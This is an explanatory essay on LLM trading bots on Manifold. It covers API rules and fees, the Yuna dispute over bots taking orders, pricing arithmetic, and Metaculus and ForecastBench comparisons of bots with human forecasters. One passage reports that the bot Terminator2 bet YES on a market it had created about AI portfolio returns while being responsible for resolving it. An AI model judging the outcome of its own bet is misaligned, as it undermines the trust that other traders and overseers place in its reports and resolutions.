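# Should LLM Bots Trade Alongside Humans on Manifold?

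## What Manifold allows bots to do, and why some users object

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so a share's price can be read as the probability of that event. Manifold runs such markets with a play-money currency called mana (M). New users get M1,000 free and can buy more, but nobody can turn mana back into cash. A winning share pays M1. If YES shares on an election question cost M0.50, the price implies a 50% chance, and a trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain an average of M0.10 per share. Buying YES raises the price, and if it rises too far, someone else can profit by buying NO. Manifold says in its FAQ that the price converges in this way on the market's best estimate.

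Manifold's users write the questions, and whoever creates a market also decides how it resolves. Creators may use personal judgement, and moderators overturn their decisions only in exceptional cases.

Manifold fills each bet first from limit orders, which are other users' offers to bet at a stated probability, and then from an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to trade and moves the price with each bet. In Manifold's own example, the price is 50% and a user offers M10 on YES at 40%, enough to buy 25 shares at M0.40 each. The offer waits until the price falls to 40% and somebody bets M15 on NO, paying the remaining M0.60 for each share. Leaving an offer like this is called making. Taking is placing a bet that fills at once, either by using up a waiting offer or by moving the formula's price. A market's liquidity is the mana available to trade against, and the more there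 is, the larger the bet needed to shift the probability.

Metaculus, the other forecasting site relevant here, has no trading. Users submit probabilities, which the site scores and combines into a Community Prediction. Bots on Metaculus compete mostly in their own tournaments, whereas bots on Manifold bet in the same markets as everybody else. Manifold's arrangement raises the issues of how well the bots forecast and how their presence affects a forecast they share with people. These issues are separate because a bot could be an excellent forecaster and still drive humans out of a market.

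### The rules and how they changed

Manifold's API lets programs read questions and place bets without a web page. As of February 2026, its documentation lists bots and automated trading systems among the permitted uses. Manifold caps traffic at 500 requests a minute per IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and asks operators not to get round the cap by using several addresses. Posting a comment through the API costs M1, and the fee list doesn't mention bets. Operators may not scrape the site by other means, and they need a licence to train AI models on the data for commercial purposes, though academic, personal and non-commercial training is free. The licence rule covers only training, so it doesn't apply to someone who asks an existing language model for a probability and bets on the answer.

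Manifold's rules for bots have been both stricter and looser than they are now. An early version of its documentation had no limits or fees for bots between the log-in instructions and the list of commands. By August 2023 Manifold invited people to use the API for any purpose, but asked them to average fewer than 10 bets a minute and make fewer than 100 reads a second. It also charged M0.25 on every automated bet, sale or limit order. By July 2024 it had replaced the guideline on bets with a general limit of 1,000 requests a minute, and it still charged the fee. By February 2026 it had halved the general limit and dropped the fee. Manifold doesn't explain any of these changes in the documentation.

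The end of the fee is probably the most important change. The fee was M0.25 per bet, which is 2.5% of a M10 bet but 25% of a M1 bet, so it fell hardest on bots that make many tiny corrections. A bot betting around the clock at the old limit of 10 bets a minute would have paid M3,600 a day. Without the fee, a bot can profit from moving a price by a point or less. The request limit hardly restrains such a bot, because it can subscribe to Manifold's live feed of every new bet instead of repeatedly requesting prices.

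### Accounts, labels and the bots' league

A bot on Manifold is an ordinary account run by a program. *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!*, an unofficial guide from March 2024, advises operators to open a separate account for the bot and then submit a pull request (a proposed edit to a public code repository) to get the bot label. The label appears in the account's public record as a field called isBot, which any program can look up.

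The bot label seems to depend largely on whether the operator asks for it. Any account, including a person's main one, can have an API key, so its owner can bet both by hand and by script under the same name. The old fee rule accounted for this by covering both bets placed through the API and bets by any account marked as a bot. The guide treats opening a second account for a bot as normal and suggests borrowing mana from another user to get it started. The usage rules in the API documentation allow one key per account and don't limit how many accounts a person may run.

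Manifold also ranks its users in leagues, with tiers such as Platinum, Diamond and Masters, and places them anew each season according to their trading. The leagues were still running in September 2025. Bots have had their own, the Silicon League. *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), from Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, mentions this league and remarks that lots of bots make lots of money. Bots are separated from humans only in the rankings, so a bot in the Silicon League can still win mana from human traders.

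### What the bots do

At least in early 2024, most bots on Manifold did no forecasting in the usual sense. Astral Codex Ten described them as "boring" bots that bought whenever a price dropped low enough or traded on price differences between two nearly identical questions.

Trading on such a gap is arbitrage, and *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* includes a simple example. Its sample program watches two markets on whether Joe Biden would win the 2024 election. When their prices differ by more than two points, it bets M10 on YES in the lower-priced market and M10 on NO in the other. If the prices are 40% and 45%, a YES share at M0.40 and a NO share at M0.55 cost M0.95 together, and one of them will pay M1 whoever wins, provided both creators resolve their questions the same way. The bot's trades bring the two prices closer together, but its profit doesn't depend on which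 price was more accurate. The strategy was popular enough that one user set up a Manifold market as an investment round for an arbitrage bot, with the profits to go to the investors.

Other bots in the guide use different strategies. Yuna reads live odds from sportsbooks and bets when Manifold's price lags behind them. Botlab trades against new and unprofitable users, and an older version mostly bet on mean reversion, the tendency of a price that has just jumped to drift back. Ithaca takes offers and copies other people's trades, but the guide's author claims to know nothing else about it. Manifold also has its own trading bot, acc, which the guide lists as having the shortest delay of any bot.

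Delay matters because a mispriced share goes to whoever reaches it first. Manifund's *More bots, better predictions!*, a funding pitch by a user who wanted to improve the API, complains that many of the API's features are undocumented, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and that some experienced users read Manifold's database directly to save time. Speed also counted in the contest that Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reviewed. Everyone in the top 20 was a very accurate predictor, so apart from luck, the difference between first and twentieth place came more from reacting quickly to news, picking up other people's bad bets and choosing markets that would resolve soon. Several of the top performers had programmed bots to help.

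A fast bot can earn a lot of mana without knowing much about the future, so a trader's mana is a doubtful measure of forecasting skill, even though it limits how far that trader can move a price. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people can also earn mana by asking engaging questions, or by completing tasks on which they have set up markets themselves.

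LLM bots get their probabilities from a large language model. The open-source package *ManifoldBot* includes one that asks a GPT model for a probability and bets if it differs from the market price by at least five percentage points. By February 2024 Manifold had a Humans vs. Bots tournament with a prize of M250,000. Unlike bots that copy a bookmaker's odds or compare matching questions, an LLM bot can trade on questions with no outside price, such as when an AI company will release its next model. Its accuracy on such questions would have to be tested, since the sportsbook bots' results are little evidence of it.

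### The Yuna proposal

A bot operator posting as Yuna started the best-documented dispute over bots on Manifold by opening a market on whether the site would stop bots from taking orders on sports questions, or let creators stop them, before 2025. Yuna wrote that bot taking on sports adds no value to the site and "just ruins the fun for humans". The operator favoured a switch that each creator could set, with bot taking allowed by default. Under this proposal, bots could still make orders, and Manifold would reward them for it.

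Another user, Gen, asked what the harm was, since people could still get fair odds and a fast human could also fill a limit order just before a player fumbled the ball. Yuna replied that the harm came with large bets. A bookmaker gives slightly bad odds but accepts large stakes at them. On Manifold, a large bet in a market with little liquidity pushes the price far from any sensible value, so the bettor gets terrible odds on average, and a bot collects the difference within seconds. Without bots, the mispricing would remain until a person found it, and people who find such mistakes come back for more. If bots could only make offers, not take them, people could bet large sums against those offers at tolerable prices. Yuna therefore predicted that human engagement would be lowest if bots could take offers, higher with no bots, and far higher with bots that only make offers.

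The weak point of a ban on taking offers is that making them is harder, because a bot has to manage its positions and cancel offers as the game changes. Gen suggested forcing sports bots to post offers of at least M100 that they could not withdraw for three to five minutes. Yuna answered that in a live game any wait over a second would make this unprofitable, because a goal just before the final whistle can turn a good bet at 99% into a total loss. A ban on taking might therefore leave some live markets with very little bot trading of either kind. Yuna proposed banning it anyway and letting the operators work out how to profit from making offers.

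Gen also noticed that taking bots supply a kind of liquidity. A person can build up a large position at a fair price by placing many small bets, each just big enough to make the bot push the price back. But this is tedious, and Gen considered it a poor form of liquidity.

None of these objections is about accuracy. Yuna conceded that bots are an improvement if the purpose is accurate prediction, and argued only that the world doesn't need better sports predictions when every bookmaker publishes them. That concession is hard to extend to other subjects, because Yuna's bets were accurate because the bookmakers' predictions were, and a bot trading on a question about AI policy has no such source.

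The objections that drew support concerned human participation. One commenter had kept a screenshot of a cricket market with some 80 bets by a single bot, and thought that 20 bets by ten humans would have drawn many more viewers through the site's recommendations. A creator of basketball questions reported a decline in human activity, with the bots Yuna and Ithaca sometimes the only bettors, and said that bets by bots earned creators nothing. Under its guidelines, Manifold pays a creator M5 for each of the first 50 unique traders and M1 for each one after that, while a yes/no market costs M50 to create. A creator therefore needs ten traders to recover the cost, and bots don't count toward that number if the basketball creator is right. Manifold also adds M20 of liquidity for each of the first 50 traders, so a market that fails to attract people may also stay short of liquidity.

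In the Manifold thread, defenders of bots mostly argued that bots make prices more accurate. A user called BDStraw thought it a bad precedent to suppress "the best and fastest information" for the sake of engagement, and added that losing to Yuna teaches people how good bookmakers' odds are. Yuna replied that people would also learn this from successful humans, but more slowly. Another user, dglid, said inaccurate prices would not serve Manifold's stated ambition of producing forecasts that companies and newspapers rely on. Contrary to Yuna, dglid also suspected that bots on the obvious sports markets had pushed people to invent questions that bots could not dominate, and that overall activity had gone up. When dglid asked whether the proposal should extend to every subject with public data to copy, another commenter said that the logic covered all profitable bot trading, and that sports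 just produced the most events that are fun to bet on.

After reading the creators' reports, BDStraw conceded that Yuna did seem to be bad for Manifold. The evidence was still thin. One side had a screenshot and a few creators' impressions, and the other had a hunch. Nobody in the thread compared similar markets with and without bots. The switch would have made that comparison possible, which was much of its appeal to Yuna, but creators who turned bots off might have differed from the rest in other ways.

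Manifold seems not to have adopted the idea, since the market-creation settings in its documentation in February 2026 include no way to keep bots out or to stop them taking. One commenter said the leadership was strongly inclined to let such things run their natural course, and guessed that most users, if polled, would call the result bad for the site. The market on the change, which would resolve NO if the change had not arrived before 2025, was trading at 9% in December 2024.

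Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, has since tried something close to Yuna's idea, using fees instead of a ban. In January 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets*, it began charging only takers on its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets and introduced rebates for makers, to improve liquidity and discourage bots. Manifold's old fee of M0.25 applied to both automated limit orders and automated bets, so it gave bots no reason to prefer making to taking.

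## How an LLM bot trades on Manifold and moves the price

### From question to bet

An LLM bot reads the question and the creator's resolution criteria, searches for news, gets a probability from a language model and compares it with the market price. It bets if the gap is wide enough. *ManifoldBot* sets the threshold at five points and also requires the model's confidence to be at least 60%.

Terminator2 is a useful example because its web page lists its expensive mistakes. The user marbinner built it, and in early 2026 it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ordinary software refreshes the bot's prices every 15 minutes and flags any that have moved more than ten points or differ by that much from prices on other platforms. About every 20 minutes, Claude gets a summary of this, along with a second opinion from a faster language model, and decides what to trade.

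A bot can make mistakes as early as reading the question. Terminator2 lost M12.53 on a market about whether a new Claude model would appear because it assumed the question was only about the expected Sonnet 5, when the release of Opus 4.6 also counted. Bots can also misjudge dates. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a trading agent that, at the end of 2025, saw almost no chance of Tim Cook stepping down as Apple's chief executive before 2027. It reasoned that only a few days of the year were left, but all of 2026 remained.

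The news search can return false information. Terminator2's searches repeatedly turned up confident articles about the launch of models that didn't exist yet, so the bot now has a rule to check the company's own announcement before trading on a release. A search can also stop a bad bet. *trader-alpha* (2026), a Manifold bot that runs on xAI's Grok, logged a 46% chance that Tesla would run driverless robotaxis in at least three US metropolitan areas, when the market price was 92%. It then found Reuters reports of such rides in Dallas and Houston and skipped the bet.

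How a bot turns news into a probability is harder to check. FutureSearch, a company whose system powered a bot called Nermit in the 2024 Humans vs. Bots tournament, uses separate prompts to find similar past events, estimate how often they turned out a given way, and adjust that figure for recent news. Astral Codex Ten tested the system on whether Nikki Haley would win the 2028 presidential election. The system started from her 71% win rate in past elections, mostly for governor of South Carolina, and then seemed to mistake news about the 2024 race for news about 2028. Its final answer of 10% was plausible, so someone who saw only that number would have had no reason to suspect the reasoning.

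The bot also has to keep its bets in line with its estimates. Terminator2 held NO shares in four markets about the release of GPT-5.4 while its estimate climbed from 20% to 92%. It never sold, and lost M429. Its forecasts had followed events quite well, so the loss came purely from its failure to trade on them.

### What a bet does to the price

When no limit order is in the way, the bot trades against a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares. Manifold prices yes/no questions by the rule

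y^p · n^(1−p) = k

where p and k stay constant during a trade. Suppose the bot bets on YES. Its mana creates equal numbers of YES and NO shares, since one of each is always worth M1 together. These go into the pool, and the bot takes out YES shares until the left side equals k again. The price of YES is p·n / (p·n + (1−p)·y), so it rises as YES shares leave. The constant p lets a market open at a price other than 50% without wasting shares, as *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) explains.

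In a market with p = 0.5, a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, and no fees, the price is 50% and k is 100. A bot that moves the price to 60% spends M22.47 and gets 40.82 YES shares, at an average of M0.55 each. If the right probability is 60%, each share is worth M0.60 on average, and the bot's expected gain is about M2.0. If the right probability is 50%, the bot's expected loss is about M2.1, and another trader can make the same amount in expectation by spending M18.35 on NO, which brings the price back to 50%.

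The reward shrinks quickly as the error in the price gets smaller. If the right probability is 55%, moving the price there is worth only M0.50, a quarter as much as in the ten-point case, and Manifold's old fee would have taken half of it. More liquidity raises the reward. With 200 shares of each kind in the pool, every cost and gain in the example doubles.

A bot with a good estimate can still bet too much. Many bots set their stakes by the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. At a fixed price of 50% and a believed chance of 60%, the formula gives 20%, or M200 for a new account with M1,000. Cautious bettors stake a quarter of that, M50. But the price on Manifold isn't fixed, and in this small pool both stakes are too large:

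| Bet on YES | Price afterwards | Expected result if 60% is right | Expected result if 50% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| M10.55 | 55% | +M1.5 | −M0.5 |
| M22.47 | 60% | +M2.0 | −M2.1 |
| M50 | 69% | M0 | −M8.3 |
| M200 | 90% | −M40 | −M67 |

Even the cautious stake moves the price enough to erase the bot's whole advantage. *ManifoldBot* adjusts its stakes for this effect, and Terminator2's betting calculator recommends limit orders for bets above M25.

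### The case for open entry, tried on two AI questions

This arithmetic is the main argument for letting any bot trade without inspecting it first. A bot with better estimates than the market earns mana and can move more prices, while a bot with worse estimates loses mana to the traders who correct it.

The example makes the link between accuracy and profit look stronger than it is. In classical theory, the two are equivalent only when traders deal with a particular kind of automated market maker, according to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026). On Manifold, a bot's profit also depends on which limit orders it reaches and how quickly.

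In Manifold's market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, people corrected a bot called Terminator2. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles for AI systems, and the deadline was the end of March 2026. In mid-February Terminator2 bought NO at least five times, at prices between about 45% and 60%, while estimating the chance at around 5%. It reasoned that the best score so far was 54%, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 84.6%. Each time other traders pushed the price up, the bot bought more NO, and it attributed one jump to "speculative money, not new information". One user bought YES and told the bot that its analysis was outdated. Another called it a stupid bot and gave it the new score.

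The correction raised the bot's estimate to about 40%, with the same 43 days left. The bot then sold about 100 NO shares at once. They were worth about M45 at the quoted price of 55%, but it got M23 for them, and by Terminator2's own account the sale pushed the price to 92%. So in fixing its mistake, the bot moved the market much further than the new score could justify, based on its revised estimate.

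It's less clear that the people had the better price. The price on Manifold was 57% at around that time, but it fell to 20% by 23 February, rose to 32% by 7 March and was 18% later that month. Terminator2's estimate of 5% rested on an outdated fact, but the market ended up closer to 5% than to 57%. In early March, an account labelled as a bot repeated the outdated fact. It bought NO at 29% and put the best scores by a single model at 30–50%, although the notes at the top of the question already included the 84.6% score.

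That market had 63 traders, a deadline a few weeks away and a public score to check. Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model* had three traders and M189 of trading when a bot that estimated a 95% chance of YES added M81 of YES to the M53 it already held. With so few others trading, the price largely reflected that bot's opinion. Its evidence was a result on a test called CyberGym, which isn't one of the question's four example benchmarks, so the bet also relied on the creator accepting that result.

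More bots might fix such quiet markets. Astral Codex Ten reports an argument by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that people won't bother with a market that has a $50 subsidy but thousands of AIs will, since they work for less than a dollar an hour. This is a good argument that bots would give small markets more attention, but they also need to disagree for good reasons. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that LLM traders in simulated markets tended to fail together on hard questions. More bots also wouldn't shorten the time a trader has to wait for the payout.

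### Payoffs that come late, depend on the creator, or never come

In the worked example, the trader who brought the price back to 50% spent M18.35 and expected a gain of about 11%. That is an excellent return over six weeks, but if the question resolves in ten years, it is about 1% a year. The mana is also tied up until then, unless someone will buy the shares earlier at a good price. Terminator2's calculator reduces the stake on distant questions for this reason. A wrong price on a question about AI in the late 2030s can therefore last even when many people can see that it's wrong.

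Manifold tries to help with loans against existing positions. Every user can claim interest-free loans daily, at 1–3% of the value of their positions. Paying members can also take margin loans, which cost 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, so the interest would cancel the gain in the example within roughly a year. The free loans help someone with small positions in many distant questions, but they help less with a large bet on one of them, because nobody may borrow more than 5% of their equity (the value of their positions minus what they owe) against a single market. A market also needs more than ten traders before anyone can borrow against it, so the multi-agent question, with three, wouldn't have qualified.

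Loans can't remove the risk that the creator resolves a question in an unexpected way. In the ARC-AGI-2 market, a startup called Confluence Labs reported 97.9% on the public puzzles with software built around Gemini. The creator then ruled that general-purpose software around a model was allowed but software designed for this benchmark was not. One trader sold their YES shares and complained that the question had changed, and the person behind the creator's account offered to cover the loss. A bot can underestimate this risk when it holds several positions. Terminator2 once had M960 spread over ten answers in one market and treated them as separate bets, although one creator would resolve them all. It now puts at most M300 into any market.

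On questions about human extinction, YES pays out only if nobody is left to collect, so a YES buyer can profit only by selling to someone else before then. A NO buyer gets paid if humanity survives. Traders who care about mana will therefore push the price down whether the risk is small or large, and so will a bot that trades for profit, no matter how good its estimate of the risk is.

A trader who doesn't mind losing mana can hold the price up. The Effective Altruism Forum essay that complains about unearned mana also says that a few very rich accounts hold the prices of some long-term markets, often on extinction from AI, wherever they want. The essay accepts that they may be doing this to draw attention to the risk, but says it still biases the forecast. A frequent Manifold user replied that incentives can't work for extinction questions on any platform, "because you'd be dead". The same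 user argued that the richest accounts mostly belong to good traders and that past windfalls have little effect on prices today. The first reply is right, but it shows only that other prediction markets have the same problem, which is no reason to trust Manifold's price. The second is beside the point here, since skill at trading on news and elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and Manifold lets users with more equity borrow more.

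### What LLM bots have earned

A GPT-4 bot was not making a consistent profit in January 2024, according to a Manifold question about future bots. A month later, the LLM bots in the Humans vs. Bots tournament seemed to be making small profits, with GPT in the lead, but those were interim standings.

The same question set a stricter test of whether any bot could profit on 1,000 randomly chosen markets in December 2024 by betting M1 or nothing on each. The rules were meant to reward broad judgement over tricks with prices. The question drew 253 traders but hardly any bot builders, and its creator, CDBiddulph, eventually entered a bot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bot bet in 913 markets and lost M24, so the question resolved NO.

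CDBiddulph blamed the loss mainly on underconfident estimates. The bot didn't see the market price, and where a market stood at 97% it might estimate 88% and buy NO. But such a bet loses money on average only if the true chance is above 97%. If the chance is exactly 97%, NO shares bought at M0.03 win often enough to break even. Another user, Ziddletwix, argued that true chances above the market price are normal for such markets in December, because people forget to update their prices as a deadline gets close. Luck could also explain the result. A single bet on an earthquake in California had won the bot M34, more than its whole final loss. With M1 bets at even odds, chance alone would typically move the total by about M30 either way.

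thequantummilkman (2025), in *Prediction Market Thoughts part 3*, suggested turning the deadline effect into a strategy. A bot could look for questions of the form "Will X happen by this date?" that nobody had traded in for a while, and work out from the last price how far it should have fallen since. That would probably make money, and it would improve stale prices, without the bot knowing anything about X.

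By 2026 traders had become much more optimistic. In February Terminator2 created the market *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*, on whether any autonomous agent would show a verified return above 10% by the end of the year. The price reached 88%. One user thought that Dagonet, another trading bot, had already done it, but Dagonet's account mixed trading profits with loans, bonuses and withdrawals, so its return was hard to establish. In June Accrue's *(AGENT) Claudius Maximus*, a listing of Terminator2's markets, showed the question as resolved at a last price of 94% but did not give the outcome. Terminator2 had bet YES and, as the market's creator, was also responsible for judging the outcome.

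A 10% return wouldn't prove much about a bot's forecasting, since bots can earn mana just by being fast. Terminator2 monitored the market constantly but still lost about M1,930 on the ten mistakes its page lists as lessons, nearly twice the M1,000 baseline for its return. The list leaves out winning bets, so it doesn't show whether the bot made a profit overall.

A fairer test compares a bot's probabilities with the prices it saw. *trader-alpha* does this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. In August 2026 the bot scored 0.1896 and the market price 0.1891, a result the page labels "not beating the price". The difference is tiny and comes from only 16 resolved forecasts. The bot had another 554 positions open, many of them on questions that run to the end of 2027.

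## How Metaculus tests bots against humans, and the results

A bot's profit on Manifold depends on speed and luck as well as forecasting skill. Metaculus tries to measure skill alone through a series of tournaments, which it began in 2024 as the AI Forecasting Benchmark. The tournaments are now part of FutureEval, the home for AI forecasting that Metaculus introduced in February 2026. The main tournament is open to anyone who builds a bot, and Metaculus offers $50,000 in prizes each season. FutureEval also has a leaderboard of language models that all use the same simple prompt.

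### The tournament

The bots forecast through Metaculus's API with no human in the loop. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots took part, 111 of them from outside Metaculus. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Builders could switch to a newer model or rewrite their prompts during the season, but at that pace they could hardly have checked each answer by hand. The results are based on 297 questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

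Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, so they may sometimes have had fresher news.

Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Otherwise, a bot could have tied with the Pros on every question by copying their combined forecast, without knowing anything about the subjects. According to Wilson and Bash, Metaculus also hid the forecasts from its Quarterly Cup when the tournament used questions from the Cup in early 2025.

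Metaculus's main comparison is between a team of ten bots and a team of ten Pros. It picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros didn't answer, then compares the two teams on the questions both answered. Picking the bots by their scores on those questions would favour bots that got lucky on them. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

### The head-to-head score

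For each yes/no question, Metaculus takes the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, and calculates

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Suppose the bots forecast 70% and the Pros forecast 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or −13.4. If it doesn't happen, the score uses the probabilities they gave to that outcome, 30% and 20%, and the bots get +40.5. The bots' possible gain is three times their possible loss, but if the Pros' forecast is right, the bots gain only one time in five and lose 2.6 points per question on average. If the bots' forecast is right, they gain 2.8 on average.

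These averages are small compared with the swing on any single question. Over 99 questions like this one, luck would typically shift the bots' average score by about 2.2 points in either direction, nearly as much as the Pros' advantage. It would take about 280 questions for that advantage to be twice the typical effect of luck.

### Results since 2024

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. A negative score means the bots did worse than the Pros.

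| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | No |

The bots would score −20.03 if they always gave 65% to outcomes that the Pros gave 80%, and −1.25 if they gave those outcomes 79%. The intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement.

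The apparent decline before that is less certain because the mix of questions changed. The 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions. In 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, where the Pros' lead tends to be larger. Yes/no questions are the closest match to most Manifold markets, and on those alone the bot team went from −14.8 in Q2 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026, although the spring figure is based on only 63 questions.

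The summer gap of 0.26 points is far from statistically significant. Two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart by luck about 93.5% of the time (two-sided p = 0.935).

That doesn't prove the teams are equal, because the spring interval runs from a bot lead of more than two points to a Pro lead of nearly five. The summer score is closer to zero but less precise, since its interval in the table, worked out from the p-value, is wider. The Q4 2024 gap of 8.9 points was not significant either, but the Pros then won the next two seasons by about twice as much.

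In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A team less confident than its opponent would produce this pattern. In the example of 70% against 80%, the bots usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot. Counting only wins would make the Pros seem much further ahead than they were.

### One bot, ten bots or all of them

The near-tie is between teams, and individual bots have done worse. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, only four Pros did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

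Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. On its own, the best bot of the spring season scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros had already read each other's forecasts, so combining them probably added less independent information. A bot trading on Manifold acts alone, so −4.51 is a better comparison than the team score, even for a very good bot.

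Larger teams did worse. In spring, scores fell once the team grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, Wilson found that all 274 bots together scored −12.08, slightly worse than the top ten in Q3 2024. In the terms used above, that is like giving 71% to outcomes the Pros gave 80%. Weak bots pull the median away from the good bots' forecasts, and mistakes that bots share don't cancel out.

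A market might do better with the same 274 bots. A median gives the worst bot as much weight as the best, whereas on Manifold a bot that keeps losing mana has less to bet with. But this takes a while. In the earlier example of a small market, a bot that wrongly pushed the price from 50% to 60% lost M2.1 on average, so a new account's M1,000 would cover more than 400 such losses.

Results also depend on the kind of bot. Metaculus enters its own bots, which search the news, run the same prompt of about 30 lines through a language model five times, and combine the answers. One came first in Q1 2025 and another came second in Q2. By spring 2026 the best of them ranked 18th, behind bots with more elaborate software for research and forecasting. *ManifoldBot*'s basic GPT trader is more like Metaculus's simple bots than like the ten in the bot team.

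Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring, so building a good bot doesn't require a company. Metaculus also compared eight pairs of its own bots, and in every pair the version that let the model reason for longer beat the standard version. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus lets people and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with a prize pool of $5,000 in autumn 2026. In its general competition rules, Metaculus (2025) bars bots from winning prizes unless a competition allows it, as the bot tournaments do. Humans may use AI tools as long as their final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. That condition would be hard to enforce, since someone who copies a model's 70% forecast can claim to agree with it.

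In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus's own bots were much further down. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the best placing among them in three recent Cups:

| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
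|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In the spring, the bot finished in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who answered most of the questions. Everyone who finished ahead of it had also answered most of them. A high place in the Cup therefore takes persistence as well as accuracy, and answering many questions takes little effort for a bot.

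Bots were doing better in the summer Cup. On 20 August, while it was still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first (a bot called laertes), fourth and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings but compares them to exhibition results. That caution carries some weight because de Neufville works with Preseen. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

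Some of the bots' success comes from research that few people would bother to do. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs for one Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels for another. De Neufville adds that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so AI may also account for some of the accuracy of the people who ranked above the bots in the Cup.

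The Cup would come closer to Manifold's arrangement if the bots' forecasts also counted towards the Community Prediction. Metaculus doesn't make clear whether they do in its competition rules or its description of FutureEval. In the autumn Cup, Metaculus has set the Community Prediction against a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, and will add $2,500 to the prizes if the community wins. If the bots' forecasts count, Llaneras is competing against bots as well as people.

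Even then, a single bot would have much less influence than on Manifold. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Ignoring the weighting, suppose 21 people forecast every whole percentage from 40% to 60%, so that the median is 50%. One bot at 90% would raise it to 50.5%, and reaching 55% would take ten such bots. In the small Manifold market from the earlier example, one bot could move the price that far with M10.55.

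### ForecastBench as a cross-check

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified. In July 2026 its results were similar to those of the Metaculus tournaments, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, puts the typical superforecaster at 68.9 and the best specialised AI at 68.8, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100 and always saying 50% earns 50. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score just over 61.

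The superforecasters, however, answered in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the institute says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Metaculus avoids this problem by giving both teams the same questions in the same week.

ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price on some questions, so they can copy it. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench (84%) would have done better by copying the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or just rework market prices. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells the work of human superforecasters, but the criticism is fair. A bot that only matches the market price would add no information to Manifold's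 markets.

### Questions about AI

The tournaments include questions about AI, but Wilson's spring analysis breaks the scores down by question type rather than subject, so it gives no separate result for AI. The AI questions have to resolve within months. One was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and it resolved YES. Skill at such short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting what AI will be able to do in ten years.

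Results may be worse on questions about AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did. One such miss could easily be luck, since 5% events should happen one time in 20, but errors in the same direction year after year are harder to explain that way. If people and bots both expect too little progress, they could tie with each other while both being far off, and adding bots to a market wouldn't correct the price.

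### Forecasting alone and forecasting together

Hiding the forecasts makes the tournament fair, but it also prevents people and bots from influencing each other. A Pro can't learn from a bot's research or copy its mistakes. A Pro also can't lose interest because a bot always gets to the good bets first, as some of Manifold's sports bettors reportedly did.

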